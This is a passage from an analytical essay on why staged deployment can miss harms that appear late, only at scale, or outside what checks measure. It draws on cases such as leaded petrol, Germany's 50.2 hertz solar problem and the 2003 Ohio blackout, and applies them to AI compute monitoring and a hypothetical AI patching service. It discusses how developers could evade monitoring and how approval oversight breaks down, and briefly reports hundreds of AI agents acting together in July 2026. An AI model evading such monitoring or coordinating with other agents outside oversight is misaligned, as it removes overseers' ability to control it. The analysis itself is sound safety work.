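Researchers are still looking for further effects. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found signs of a higher risk at ages 60 to 69 among women born in the DES years. The evidence is weak because the researchers knew only the women's years of birth and could not tell whose mothers had taken the drug.

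### Leaded petrol

Experts predicted the harm from leaded petrol. People have known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves. In 1924, about fifteen workers who made leaded petrol were put in straitjackets, according to slides by CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a one-day hearing in the United States the following year warned that adding lead to petrol would probably harm public health. Companies sold it anyway, first in the United States and then worldwide. Governments began to phase it out in the 1970s, and a 1998 international agreement led to its removal in Europe by 2005.

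Collingridge used leaded petrol as an example of trouble that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. But people had foreseen it by 1925, when the product was still new and fairly easy to stop. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* uses leaded petrol as an example of a problem that laboratory tests could not reveal. He is right about the tests, but people had other ways to learn of the problem.

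The experts' prediction was open to dispute because the sick workers had absorbed large amounts of lead, and a short trial could not have shown whether small amounts from exhaust would harm the public over many years. If the warnings of 1925 count as recognizing the mistake, error latency was very short and correction time was at least half a century. If the people with the power to stop it also had to recognize the mistake, error latency itself lasted for decades. The second reading matters more to a gradual plan, because the plan depends on someone acting to correct mistakes.

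Health was also only one reason for the eventual correction. Lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency also based its rules on health because it feared engineers might invent a converter without platinum. Industry fought these rules up to the Supreme Court and lost.

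### Aerated concrete in British schools

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is a light, cheap and fairly weak concrete that British builders used from the 1950s until the mid-1990s, often for flat roofs. *RAAC what are the implications for schools*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives its life as about thirty years, and The Week's *Can England fix its crumbling schools?* gives thirty to forty. Builders therefore kept using it for about as long as it was expected to last, and by the time the oldest panels reached that age, most of the others were already in place.

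Several organizations noticed cracking and sagging RAAC panels in the 1990s, according to the Department for Education's *RAAC responsible bodies and education settings*. In July 2018, the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed 24 hours after the first sign of strain. The department and the Local Government Association warned building owners that December, and a committee on structural safety issued an alert in May 2019. In September 2022, the government's property office described RAAC as "now life expired", according to Schools Week's *RAAC 100 schools at risk of collapse ordered to close*.

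Schools could nevertheless keep using rooms with RAAC until 31 August 2023. That day, a few days before term started, the Department for Education's *New guidance for schools impacted by RAAC* (2023) advised them to close any area with confirmed RAAC unless they had taken precautions such as propping up the roof. The department wrote to 104 schools, having already warned 52 others. In The Education Hub's *Education Secretary my first duty is to protect the safety of pupils* (2023), the minister attributed the decision to a handful of unexpected failures, the latest only days earlier. The department's *Updated List of Education Settings with RAAC* (2023) recorded 174 confirmed cases by 19 September, with 148 of these schools and colleges teaching all their pupils in person. ThisWeekinFM's *Government Publishes Plan to Remove RAAC From all Schools in England* reports that the government later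 published a plan to remove RAAC from every school in England.

The material's expected life of thirty years was a forecast of when trouble would start. Such a forecast can prevent harm only if someone tracks where the material is and replaces it on time, and in September 2023 the department was still adding schools to its list. Waiting for visible damage was a poor alternative, because the 24 hours of warning in Kent were enough to empty a building but not to repair it.

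### Measuring a slow change in users

Software companies can sometimes measure a delayed effect while it develops. They routinely run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users. In a short test, a page with more advertisements may well earn more money. But over the following months, people who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied this learning on Google's search pages.

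Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer is not enough. After three months, the two groups differ both because one is seeing more advertisements today and because its members have changed their habits. The effect of seeing more advertisements is usually much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so it can easily hide the effect of changed habits.

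Google's simplest solution is to show both groups the same page at the end of the test. Any difference that remains must come from what they saw before. But then the researchers learn nothing until the test is over, so every day they also pick a new random set of users who normally see the ordinary page, and show them the page with more advertisements for that day only. The new set and the long-term group then see the same kind of page and differ only in their past experience. Comparing them each day lets the researchers watch the long-term group's habits change.

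In ten such studies, users' willingness to click gradually settled at a new level, at roughly the same rate in each. Whether it rose or fell depended largely on the quality of the advertisements. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business. The company was studying its own product, but the finding went against what it would have concluded from its short tests.

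*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2024) describes an experiment with a similar result at the music service Pandora. For 21 months, nine groups totaling almost 35 million listeners heard different amounts of advertising. Advertising drove people away three times as strongly as a one-month test would have indicated.

### Ways to deal with the wait

Google and Pandora both relied on groups that they kept apart for a long time, and Facebook has gone further. Since 2013, it has assigned a small random share of new users, 0.5 percent of the total in 2022, to a group that sees almost no advertisements. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered members of this group and ordinary users money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount users wanted was $31.95 in the group without advertisements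 and $31.04 among ordinary users, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's parent company, and the comparison could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percent. Still, comparing groups kept apart for nine years gives much better evidence that a harm is small than a lack of complaints over the same period.

A comparison group can be useful later even if nobody planned to follow it. In 1975, researchers looked for the daughters of women in the largest DES trial, and enrolled 83 percent of those whose mothers had taken the drug and 77 percent of those whose mothers had not. The original investigators had only wanted to know whether DES helped in pregnancy, but their records allowed a fair comparison a generation later.

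These groups make a slow harm easier to recognize, but they don't make it appear any sooner. They are also harder to arrange for a service that protects everyone. If automatic patching stops computer worms from spreading, unpatched machines benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Leaving a country without a defence for ten years just for comparison would be hard to justify.

Accelerated ageing can bring the harm forward. Engineers often test electronic parts at high temperatures, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions that wear them out. Under a standard formula, raising the temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂ speeds up ageing by a factor of

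e^((*E*/*k*)·(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)),

where temperatures are in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy the reaction needs to get started. For an *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical textbook value, going from 55 to 125 degrees Celsius speeds up ageing about 78 times, so ten years of wear take less than seven weeks. The test covers only kinds of wear that heat accelerates, and the engineers have to know *E*. For software that depends on time, acceleration can be trivial. Someone testing the Patriot could have set its clock forward by a hundred hours and found the drift in minutes. There is no comparable way to speed up a person's childhood, or the years in which people learn to get around a rule.

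Early markers are signs that appear before the harm. In the 1970s, doctors examined many DES daughters and found that some had unusual tissue in the vagina, a sign of an early or large dose. Hoover and colleagues later found that these women had significantly higher risks than other exposed women for seven of the twelve harms they studied. Google's researchers built a model that predicts long-term changes in clicking from quality measurements available within a short test, but they first had to run long studies, each usually about three months, to learn which measurements to trust. A marker is therefore more useful for the second product of a kind than for the first.

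The wrong marker is worse than none, because people who rely on it can make a mistake worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that gets worse, so its users have to search more often to find what they want. The number of searches goes up for a while, and a company that treats this number as a sign of success will make its product even worse.

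People can sometimes predict a harm from theory before there is anything to measure, as they did with leaded petrol. Animal experiments can add evidence. The National Cancer Institute reports that researchers later reproduced many of the effects of DES in rodents, which grow up and breed within months, and could use the animals to predict others. But some predicted harms never occur, and nobody can stop every product that some expert has warned about. A sensible response to a credible but uncertain warning is to limit how far the product spreads until the predicted harm has had time to appear. In 1925 that would have meant keeping leaded petrol in a few places for many years, which its makers would have resisted.

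### Rules that slowly drive developers away

Monitoring of computing sites could suffer from this kind of delay. Suppose governments require every site above a certain size to register and report its large training runs. Developers then have a reason to look for methods the rule doesn't cover, such as spreading a run over many small sites or training capable systems with less computing. They can't switch immediately, because they have already paid for large sites and the alternatives work less well at first. So in the early years, the monitoring service sees nearly all the training it is meant to track.

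Suppose developers need four years to move much of their work out of sight. Two countries adopt the rule, and the number of countries with it doubles every year. After four years, 32 countries have the rule, but only the first two have had it long enough for the problem to show. The other thirty have good records, which encourage more countries to join and perhaps to give up other protections.

The delay may shrink once developers in the first two countries have worked out how to train without large sites, because developers elsewhere can copy them. The problem would then surface almost everywhere at once, sooner than the formula predicts, but with no time for later countries to learn from earlier ones. It would also be difficult to correct, because developers would still know how to train without large sites even if governments lowered the size at which a site has to register.

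Countries without the rule would be a poor comparison group, because chips, developers and methods cross borders. An accelerated test looks more promising. A government could pay a skilled team to try to train a capable system without the monitoring service noticing. If the team succeeded within a few months, the government would learn early what the industry might do in a few years. Failure would be less informative, because a whole industry has more money and time than one team.

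The service could also track plausible early markers, such as the number of sites just below the size limit, or the difference between the number of chips sold and the number at registered sites. It would have to start before the rule took effect to know what was normal. The number of large undeclared sites would be a bad marker, because it would fall as developers moved to small ones, making the rule seem to work better every year.

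Governments could also keep their other protections until the rule had been in force in the first countries for, say, six years, which is longer than developers would probably need to build a dangerous system. That would satisfy the condition on pauses, but it would help only if nobody could build such a system faster.

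## Errors that appear only at scale

Waiting longer between stages does not help when the harm depends on how many units are in use at once, because a trial with 1 percent of users tests a different system from the one that exists when everyone has the product.

An error may appear only at scale for three reasons. Many units together may push something they all depend on past a threshold. Units may interact, for instance by competing for the same customers or staff. Or identical units may fail together because they share a defect and meet the same conditions.

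### Thresholds

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment. When a large power station fails, grid operators make up the loss from reserves, which in continental Europe can cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts (GW). Suppose a new type of generator sometimes switches itself off without warning, all units at once, and that *C* gigawatts of it are running. The shortage that the reserves can't cover is then

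max(0, *C* − 3).

The shortage is zero with 0.1 GW running and still zero with 2.9 GW, but it reaches 6 GW with 9 GW running. Anyone who extrapolated a straight line from the early results would predict no harm at any size.

The early stages can still show how much of the reserve each generator could use up. A planner can multiply this by the number of generators expected in ten years and compare the result with 3 GW. But the planner first has to realize that all the generators would switch off together, and can't learn this from a trial in which they never do.

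### Interference between users

Randomized tests have a related problem because they normally assume that what happens to one participant does not depend on who else receives the treatment. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption and call violations of it interference.

Suppose a security filter lowers the yearly risk of a break-in by *b* on each computer that has it. The attackers it turns away put more effort into their other attempts, which raises the risk on every computer by *c*·*s*, where *s* is the share of computers with the filter. If *r* is the original risk, a computer with the filter has a risk of *r* − *b* + *c*·*s*, and one without it has *r* + *c*·*s*. Comparing the two in a test gives a benefit of *b*. But once every computer has the filter, the risk is only *b* − *c* lower than *r*.

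If *b* is 8 break-ins per 1,000 computers and *c* is 6, the test shows a benefit of 8, but full deployment brings a benefit of 2. If *c* is 9, full deployment leaves everyone worse off, even though every test shows that the filter works. Adding participants or stages does not correct this, because the difference between the two groups is 8 whether the filter is on 1 percent of computers or 90 percent. Total break-ins would give a clue, but they also change for many other reasons.

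David Holtz and colleagues measured this bias on Airbnb, where people rent out homes, in a study published in 2024. The company wanted to know how a higher fee would affect bookings. If it raises the fee on a random half of the listings, some guests book one of the others instead, so bookings fall in one group and rise in the other. Holtz and colleagues ran this ordinary test alongside a second one, in which whole clusters of similar listings got the same fee, so guests had fewer close substitutes without the increase. They concluded that at least 19.76 percent of the effect found by the ordinary test came from interference, so the real effect was at most about four fifths of the measured one. The share due to interference could be higher because guests could still switch between clusters.

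### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

The European grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use, and falls when they supply less. According to Döring, of the energy consultancy Ecofys, German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required solar installations on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

This rule was reasonable for a single installation. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security*, a 2014 study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, explains that an abnormal frequency can mean a local network has lost its connection to the main grid, and that a generator that keeps such a network live endangers people. Switching off some generation is also the right response to a surplus, as long as the amount switched off is not much larger than the surplus.

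Solar power was negligible in Germany when the rule began. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 GW, about 70 percent of it on the low-voltage network. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* reports a calculation that about 9 GW could switch off at once on a sunny day, three times what the European reserve could cover. Döring put the worst case in 2012 at about 14 GW. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006.

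People found this error without a blackout because the cut-off frequency was in the rules, and engineers knew roughly how much solar power there was and how large the reserve was. Grid operators and the solar industry were working on the problem together by 2010, and in 2011 a study by Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart confirmed that a large share of existing installations needed changing. Inverters turn a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. Testing them individually could not have revealed the error, because an inverter that switched off at 50.2 hertz was doing what the rule required. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the consultancy DNV, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

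New installations could use safer settings from April 2011 and had to from January 2012. In July 2012 the government extended the requirement to existing installations above 10 kilowatts, to be met by the end of 2014. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German forum that writes technical rules for grids, had estimated that there were 315,000 such installations and that the work would cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros each. Technicians would have to visit most sites, because usually only systems well above 100 kilowatts allowed remote changes. They could manage 8,500 to 11,000 sites a month, so the work would take about three years.

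The number of installations turned out to be about 400,000. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (August 2014) reported that technicians had reached about half of them, after delays in coordinating network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. That December, ENTSO-E expected the work in Germany and a similar programme in Italy to last until the end of 2015 and possibly 2016. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) confirms that Germany completed the 50.2 hertz retrofit. It estimates that low-voltage installations with risky settings could still feed in 2.65 to 3.35 GW, close to Germany's allotted limit of 3.16 GW.

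Gradual correction succeeded here. Engineers found the error by calculation and fixed it at modest cost before it did any harm. During their search, they also found a similar error at low frequency, where wind farms and other plants with a combined capacity of 27 GW would have switched off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz.

However, the grid remained exposed for several years after people had understood the problem. ENTSO-E's simulations indicated that until the repairs were complete, a mass disconnection during high solar and wind output could have made the frequency fall so fast that cutting off the first group of customers would not have stopped a collapse. Fixing the problem in time depended partly on no such disturbance happening on a sunny day before the repairs were finished. The site visits slowed the repairs, and every installation added since 2005 had increased the number of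 visits needed.

### The Blue Cut fire

German inverters would have caused trouble by measuring the frequency correctly. In California, inverters measured it wrongly.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned through the Cajon Pass in Southern California and caused fifteen faults on high-voltage lines. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) that solar plants stopped producing power after four of these faults, although none had lost its connection to the grid. The largest loss was 1,178 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces.

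An inverter calculates the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The 11:45 fault distorted that wave for about 0.04 seconds, causing inverters of one model to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz, at which they were set to switch off within 0.01 seconds. The true frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, never fell below 59.867 hertz. This false reading accounted for about 700 MW of the loss. Another 450 MW came from inverters that were set to stop feeding in power whenever the voltage fell more than a tenth below normal.

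A misunderstanding made the fault more widespread. A table in NERC's reliability standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less. Many manufacturers took this as an order to switch off at once, but NERC meant that a plant *may* switch off in that range to protect itself. Buying inverters from several companies gives little protection if they all misread the same table.

One inverter that switches off by mistake makes no difference to a grid, so nobody would investigate it. Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found seven more losses of this kind between September 2016 and May 2017. They may have missed other brief ones, because their instruments recorded output only about every four seconds.

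The false reading was fairly easy to fix. The manufacturer replayed recordings of the fault into its inverters, reproduced the error, and agreed to make them wait five seconds before reacting to a low frequency. The response to low voltage was harder to change. One manufacturer said that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or perhaps replacement, and some inverters came from companies that no longer existed.

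The grid coped with the loss, and its frequency returned to normal in about seven minutes. Later simulations showed that a single fault could expose inverters with a capacity of about 7,200 MW to low voltage, six times what went offline that morning. So Drexler's expectation that small failures come before large ones held here, and NERC used the warning well. But the problem continued. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four disturbances between March and June 2024 in which solar plants, and in some cases wind farms and batteries, stopped supplying power after faults elsewhere on the grid. The largest loss was 1,046 MW.

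### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Units can also interfere with each other when they need attention from the same people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

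According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request confirmation first. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

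Success in smaller outages was weak evidence about larger ones, because a backlog keeps growing once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, cars wait a few seconds at most. If requests rise by just 40 percent, to 70 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, even though each car behaves exactly as before. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one needs 10 minutes to get an answer.

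Hiring more staff as the fleet grows is enough for ordinary days, when requests come at different times, but not for an event that makes every car request help at once. Waymo could have estimated the problem in advance from the number of cars and how often each requests help at a dark signal, much as German engineers estimated theirs from solar capacity. Waymo responded by giving cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross more decisively and request help less often. That relaxes a precaution, which may be right, but the company now depends more on the cars' own decisions at dark signals.

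In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. That is reasonable, because an earthquake could darken more traffic signals than the outage did, and also block roads and cut communications on the same day.

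### Cracks in French reactors

France built its nuclear power stations to a small number of standard designs, which saves money and lets operators learn from each other, but also means one fault can affect many reactors.

ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, describes how the fault was found. During a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, technicians using ultrasound found signs of damage near welds in the pipes that would inject cooling water in an emergency. The operator, EDF, reported these signs on 21 October 2021. In November it shut down the sister reactor, Civaux 2, to check it early, and found similar signs. In December, laboratory analysis of pipes cut out of Civaux 1 showed stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF soon found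 the problem at Chooz B2 and Penly 1 as well.

The stress corrosion cracking was found during an inspection for thermal fatigue, a different kind of damage caused by temperature changes, and the previous inspection, in 2011, had found no defect (EDF, 2022). ASN (2022) acknowledges that experts had not expected this kind of cracking in these pipes. In the presentation *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, Simon (2024), the head of ASN's pressure vessels division, describes the discovery as accidental and sets out an inspection programme that continues to 2026.

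In a single reactor, such cracks would have meant a long and expensive repair while the rest of the fleet supplied electricity. But when many reactors may have the same cracks, the operator has to take several offline together, and the country may run short of power. In its report for 2022, ASN calls the cracking the major event of the year for French nuclear power stations and notes that it had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity for a fault of this sort. ASN had not foreseen this particular fault, but spare capacity helps whatever the fault is.

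Standard designs also made the correction easier. Damage at Civaux 1 gave EDF a good reason to inspect the same welds in Civaux 2, which it did within weeks. If every reactor had been different, each operator might have had to find the cracks in its own reactors independently.

### What the remedies cost

Simulating the full deployment is the easiest precaution, because a computer model can include a million units before anyone has built them. ENTSO-E modeled the whole continental grid, checked the model against measurements of real disturbances, and calculated how much generation could safely share the 50.2 hertz cut-off. But a simulation includes only what its makers know about. ENTSO-E's survey for the 2014 version found more capacity at risk. Before the Blue Cut fire, a modeler would have had no reason to include inverters that misread the frequency.

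A developer can learn about unknown interactions by giving the product to everyone in one region and nobody in another. This is what Holtz and colleagues did on a small scale with clusters of listings. The price is a large loss of statistical precision, since people in one region have a lot in common. If each of *k* regions contains *m* people, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between regions, the trial is worth only as much as an ordinary one with

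*k*·*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*)

people. For 20 regions of 100,000 people each and a *ρ* of just 0.01, two million participants are worth about 2,000. By the rule of three, a clean result would then leave room for a harm to one person in 700, and the people in the trial regions would bear the full harm of any mistake.

A region may also do well only because its neighbors help. A VDE FNN guideline gives an example from the power grid. If the grid splits, each part must be able to run by itself. When some generators in a large grid can't support this, others make up for them, so nobody notices. The guideline warns that as many small installations replace large power stations that operators could test individually, a "creeping unwanted development" could go unobserved for a long time.

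Limiting the share of any one design works even against faults nobody has imagined, provided the limit is below the threshold. ENTSO-E limited generators that switch off at 50.2 hertz to 4,500 MW across the whole continental grid. Once such a limit is reached, everyone else has to use another design, which may be worse or more expensive. Someone also has to enforce the limit. ENTSO-E divided its limit among countries, but Döring and colleagues found that by the end of 2018 only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofits. Belgium, France and the Czech Republic preferred to wait until the old inverters wore out.

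Varied designs can make a total failure much less likely. In their repair, German engineers gave different types of older inverter different cut-off frequencies so that they would no longer all switch off together. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, according to Clean Energy Wire.

How much variety helps depends on how different the designs are. Suppose one system serves everyone and has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that disables all its users. Now suppose five systems replace it, each with the same chance of failure and a fifth of the users. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in a given year rises to about 4.9 percent, but the chance that three or more fail, which would disable most users, is only about 1 in 100,000. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that all five share, such as a misread standard,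 the chance of disabling most users is about 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of the risk with a single system but a hundred times the risk if failures were independent.

That improvement may well justify paying for five teams of developers. The expense is harder to justify when an attacker needs to breach only one of the five designs, because each design gives the attacker another chance to find a flaw.

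### One system that patches most of the world's computers

Suppose an AI service writes and installs patches for most of the world's computers, and sends each patch to 1 percent of them first. This trial would catch a patch that crashes every machine, but it would reveal much less about what happens if half the machines crash together.

If a bad patch disables the records of a few hospitals, nearby hospitals can take their patients, but they can't if it disables the records of most hospitals in the country. A large enough failure would also exceed technicians' capacity to repair it quickly. At roughly the pace of the first days after the CrowdStrike outage, about 1.5 million computers a day, restoring half a billion would take eleven months.

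The harm can also occur outside computing. A patch that switched off 20 million desktop computers in Europe, each using 100 watts, would remove 2 GW of demand from the grid within moments. ENTSO-E treats a loss of that size as a normal incident that the grid should be prepared for, but found a significant chance that it would push the frequency to one of the critical cut-offs if the grid was already somewhat off balance. A trial on 1 percent of those computers would reduce demand by 20 MW, which no grid operator would notice and the patching service would have no reason to measure.

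Human oversight could fail as it did in San Francisco. Suppose the service asks an engineer to approve any patch that might interrupt a hospital or a power station. This works well in a normal week. But when attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used component, thousands of requests arrive in the same hour, and the operator has to choose between leaving machines exposed and letting the service patch them without approval. The operator could prepare with a drill in which the service sends as many requests as it would during a worldwide attack.

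A single AI system would also introduce a common fault. The world's computers run many different programs, written by people who make different mistakes. If one system rewrites parts of all of them, its misunderstanding of, say, how to handle dates could end up in thousands of otherwise unrelated programs. The patches could each pass their own trials and then all fail on the same day. If the service consists of many AI agents that can communicate, they might also act together in ways that no single agent would, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

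Several patching systems would be safer, especially if no hospital network or power company relied on just one of them. Every computer could still be patched, but some would get their patches from a slower or less skilled system, and attackers would soon find out which. The systems would also have to be built differently, because two companies that build on the same AI model, or train their models on the same examples, may well make the same mistakes. Operators could measure this by giving both systems the same flawed programs and counting how often they produce the same bad patch.

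## Errors that the checks do not show

Operators can count bad patches only if their tests can detect them. An error may already be everywhere and still go unnoticed because the people responsible are measuring something it does not affect. A larger or longer trial with the same measurements would not reveal it.

### Protections that wait for an emergency

A standby safeguard does nothing visible until the event it guards against occurs, so a broken one looks the same as a working one. A stabilization would contain many such safeguards. A DNA company that screens its orders may go years without receiving a dangerous one, and a service that watches for undeclared computing sites may have nothing to find.

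Engineers can calculate how often such a safeguard will fail when it is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand explain the method in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They distinguish failures that the safeguard's own diagnostics report at once, which may disable it for a few hours, from hidden failures, which last until the next test or emergency.

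Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of *λ* per year, and a full test every *τ* years finds and repairs them. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the safeguard is dead is

1 − e^(−*λt*),

which is close to *λt* while that number is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to *λτ* just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

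average chance of being dead ≈ *λτ*/2.

At 5 percent a year with yearly tests, the approximation gives 2.5 percent. It is too high for long intervals, so the table uses the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−*λτ*))/(*λτ*).

| Time between tests | Average chance of being dead | Chance just before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 11.5% | 22% |
| 10 years | 21% | 39% |

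Most tests find nothing wrong. If a safeguard fails at a rate of 5 percent a year, about twenty yearly tests will pass, on average, before one fails, and the first ten have a 61 percent chance of all passing. Someone may then propose testing less often to save money. If the tests stop, there is a 39 percent chance that the safeguard will have failed ten years later without anyone noticing.

Many tests also exercise only part of a safeguard. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, considers a valve that must close in an emergency. Engineers can test it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years, but they can move it partway every three months. The example assumes a yearly rate of 0.9 percent for faults that the partial test finds and 0.7 percent for the others. The quarterly test cuts the average chance that the valve won't close from 3.2 to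 1.5 percent. Testing every hour would lower it only to 1.4 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

### The silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

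A control room receives far more measurements than anyone can watch, so operators rely on a program that alerts them when a line switches off or a value goes out of range. FirstEnergy's program stalled while processing one such event, and the last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The rest of the system generally kept collecting correct data, which operators could have checked screen by screen. They saw no reason to, because having no alarms is also normal on a quiet afternoon.

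At 14:41 the computer running the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed thirteen minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff finished restarting the first computer, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and the staff didn't check with the operators whether alarms were coming in.

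Meanwhile, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, three major power lines touched trees and switched off, each while carrying less than its emergency limit. The operators had received hints. At 14:32 a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly switched off, but a FirstEnergy operator, who had no alarm for it, dismissed the report. Pens on several paper charts were also drawing flat lines because they kept repeating the last value received, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

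An operator told the computer staff at 15:42 that alarms were missing, 88 minutes after the last one had appeared. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at more than 90 minutes. The staff discussed a complete restart with the operators, but by then the operators considered the grid too precarious to lose more of their displays. The blackout began less than half an hour later. According to the Task Force's simulations, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the next important line in service, so discovering the alarm failure earlier could have made a difference.

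FirstEnergy had no alarm system that would report its own failure, though one would have helped. Its check on the trees near its power lines was also poor. Staff flew over each line twice a year, and in spring 2003 they noted fewer problems than in the two previous years, even though the trees had kept growing. The investigators concluded that flights alone do not show how close a tree is to a line.

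### Testing a monitoring service

The monitoring of computing sites could also fail without anyone noticing. If a power company changes the format of its data on electricity use, the monitoring service may keep reading the last valid figures, like the pens in Ohio, and find nothing unusual for years.

The simplest remedy is to have the service send a signal at regular intervals, with an alarm if the signal stops. But the diagnostics in Ohio confirmed only that the alarm program was running, not that it could still raise alarms. A better test puts a false record of an undeclared site into the data and checks that the service flags it. Even this test doesn't check whether anyone can act on the warning. The official meant to receive it may have changed jobs, or inspectors may have no right to enter the site.

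Suppose the service has a failure rate of 5 percent a year, half of it in software that operators test every week and half in a human response that nobody rehearses. Even with the weekly tests, the chance that the service no longer works after ten years is about 22 percent. To test the software and the human response together, a government could run a large training job at a site it has kept off the register and measure how long inspectors take to arrive.

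If people know the date of a drill, they prepare, and the organization performs better than it would on an ordinary day. If drills are frequent, people may treat a real alarm as another drill. Technicians can also damage a safeguard during a test or forget to switch it back on afterward. If that happens in one test out of a hundred, the average chance that the safeguard isn't working can't fall below 1 percent, however often they test it.

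HSE advises testing much more often than emergencies occur, so that operators find hidden faults before an emergency exposes them. This works when emergencies come at random. But a developer who learns that the monitoring has broken down can start a secret training run that same week, so the average chance of failure understates the danger. Operators should therefore keep a failed test secret until they repair the fault.

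### Heart drugs that improved the wrong thing

A check can also work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors could suppress the extra beats with drugs, but nobody knew whether this prevented deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to answer that question. Enrollment began at 27 clinical centers in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to see who responded. Patients whose extra beats subsided then received either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had reached this second stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

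After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Investigators stopped both drugs that April. The final count, from NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when investigators stopped it because of excess deaths.

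Every patient in the comparison had responded to treatment by the measure that doctors were watching. Fainting and survivable rhythm disturbances gave no warning either, because they were about equally common with and without the two drugs. Small failures did not come before large ones here, contrary to Drexler's expectation. A doctor treating twenty such patients with the drugs would have expected one or two deaths in ten months, and perhaps one without them, which is too small a difference to cast suspicion on the treatment.

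The investigators found the error because they had a placebo group and counted deaths. If they had released the drugs in stages and checked only for extra heartbeats, the drugs would have passed every stage.

### The GPT-4o update

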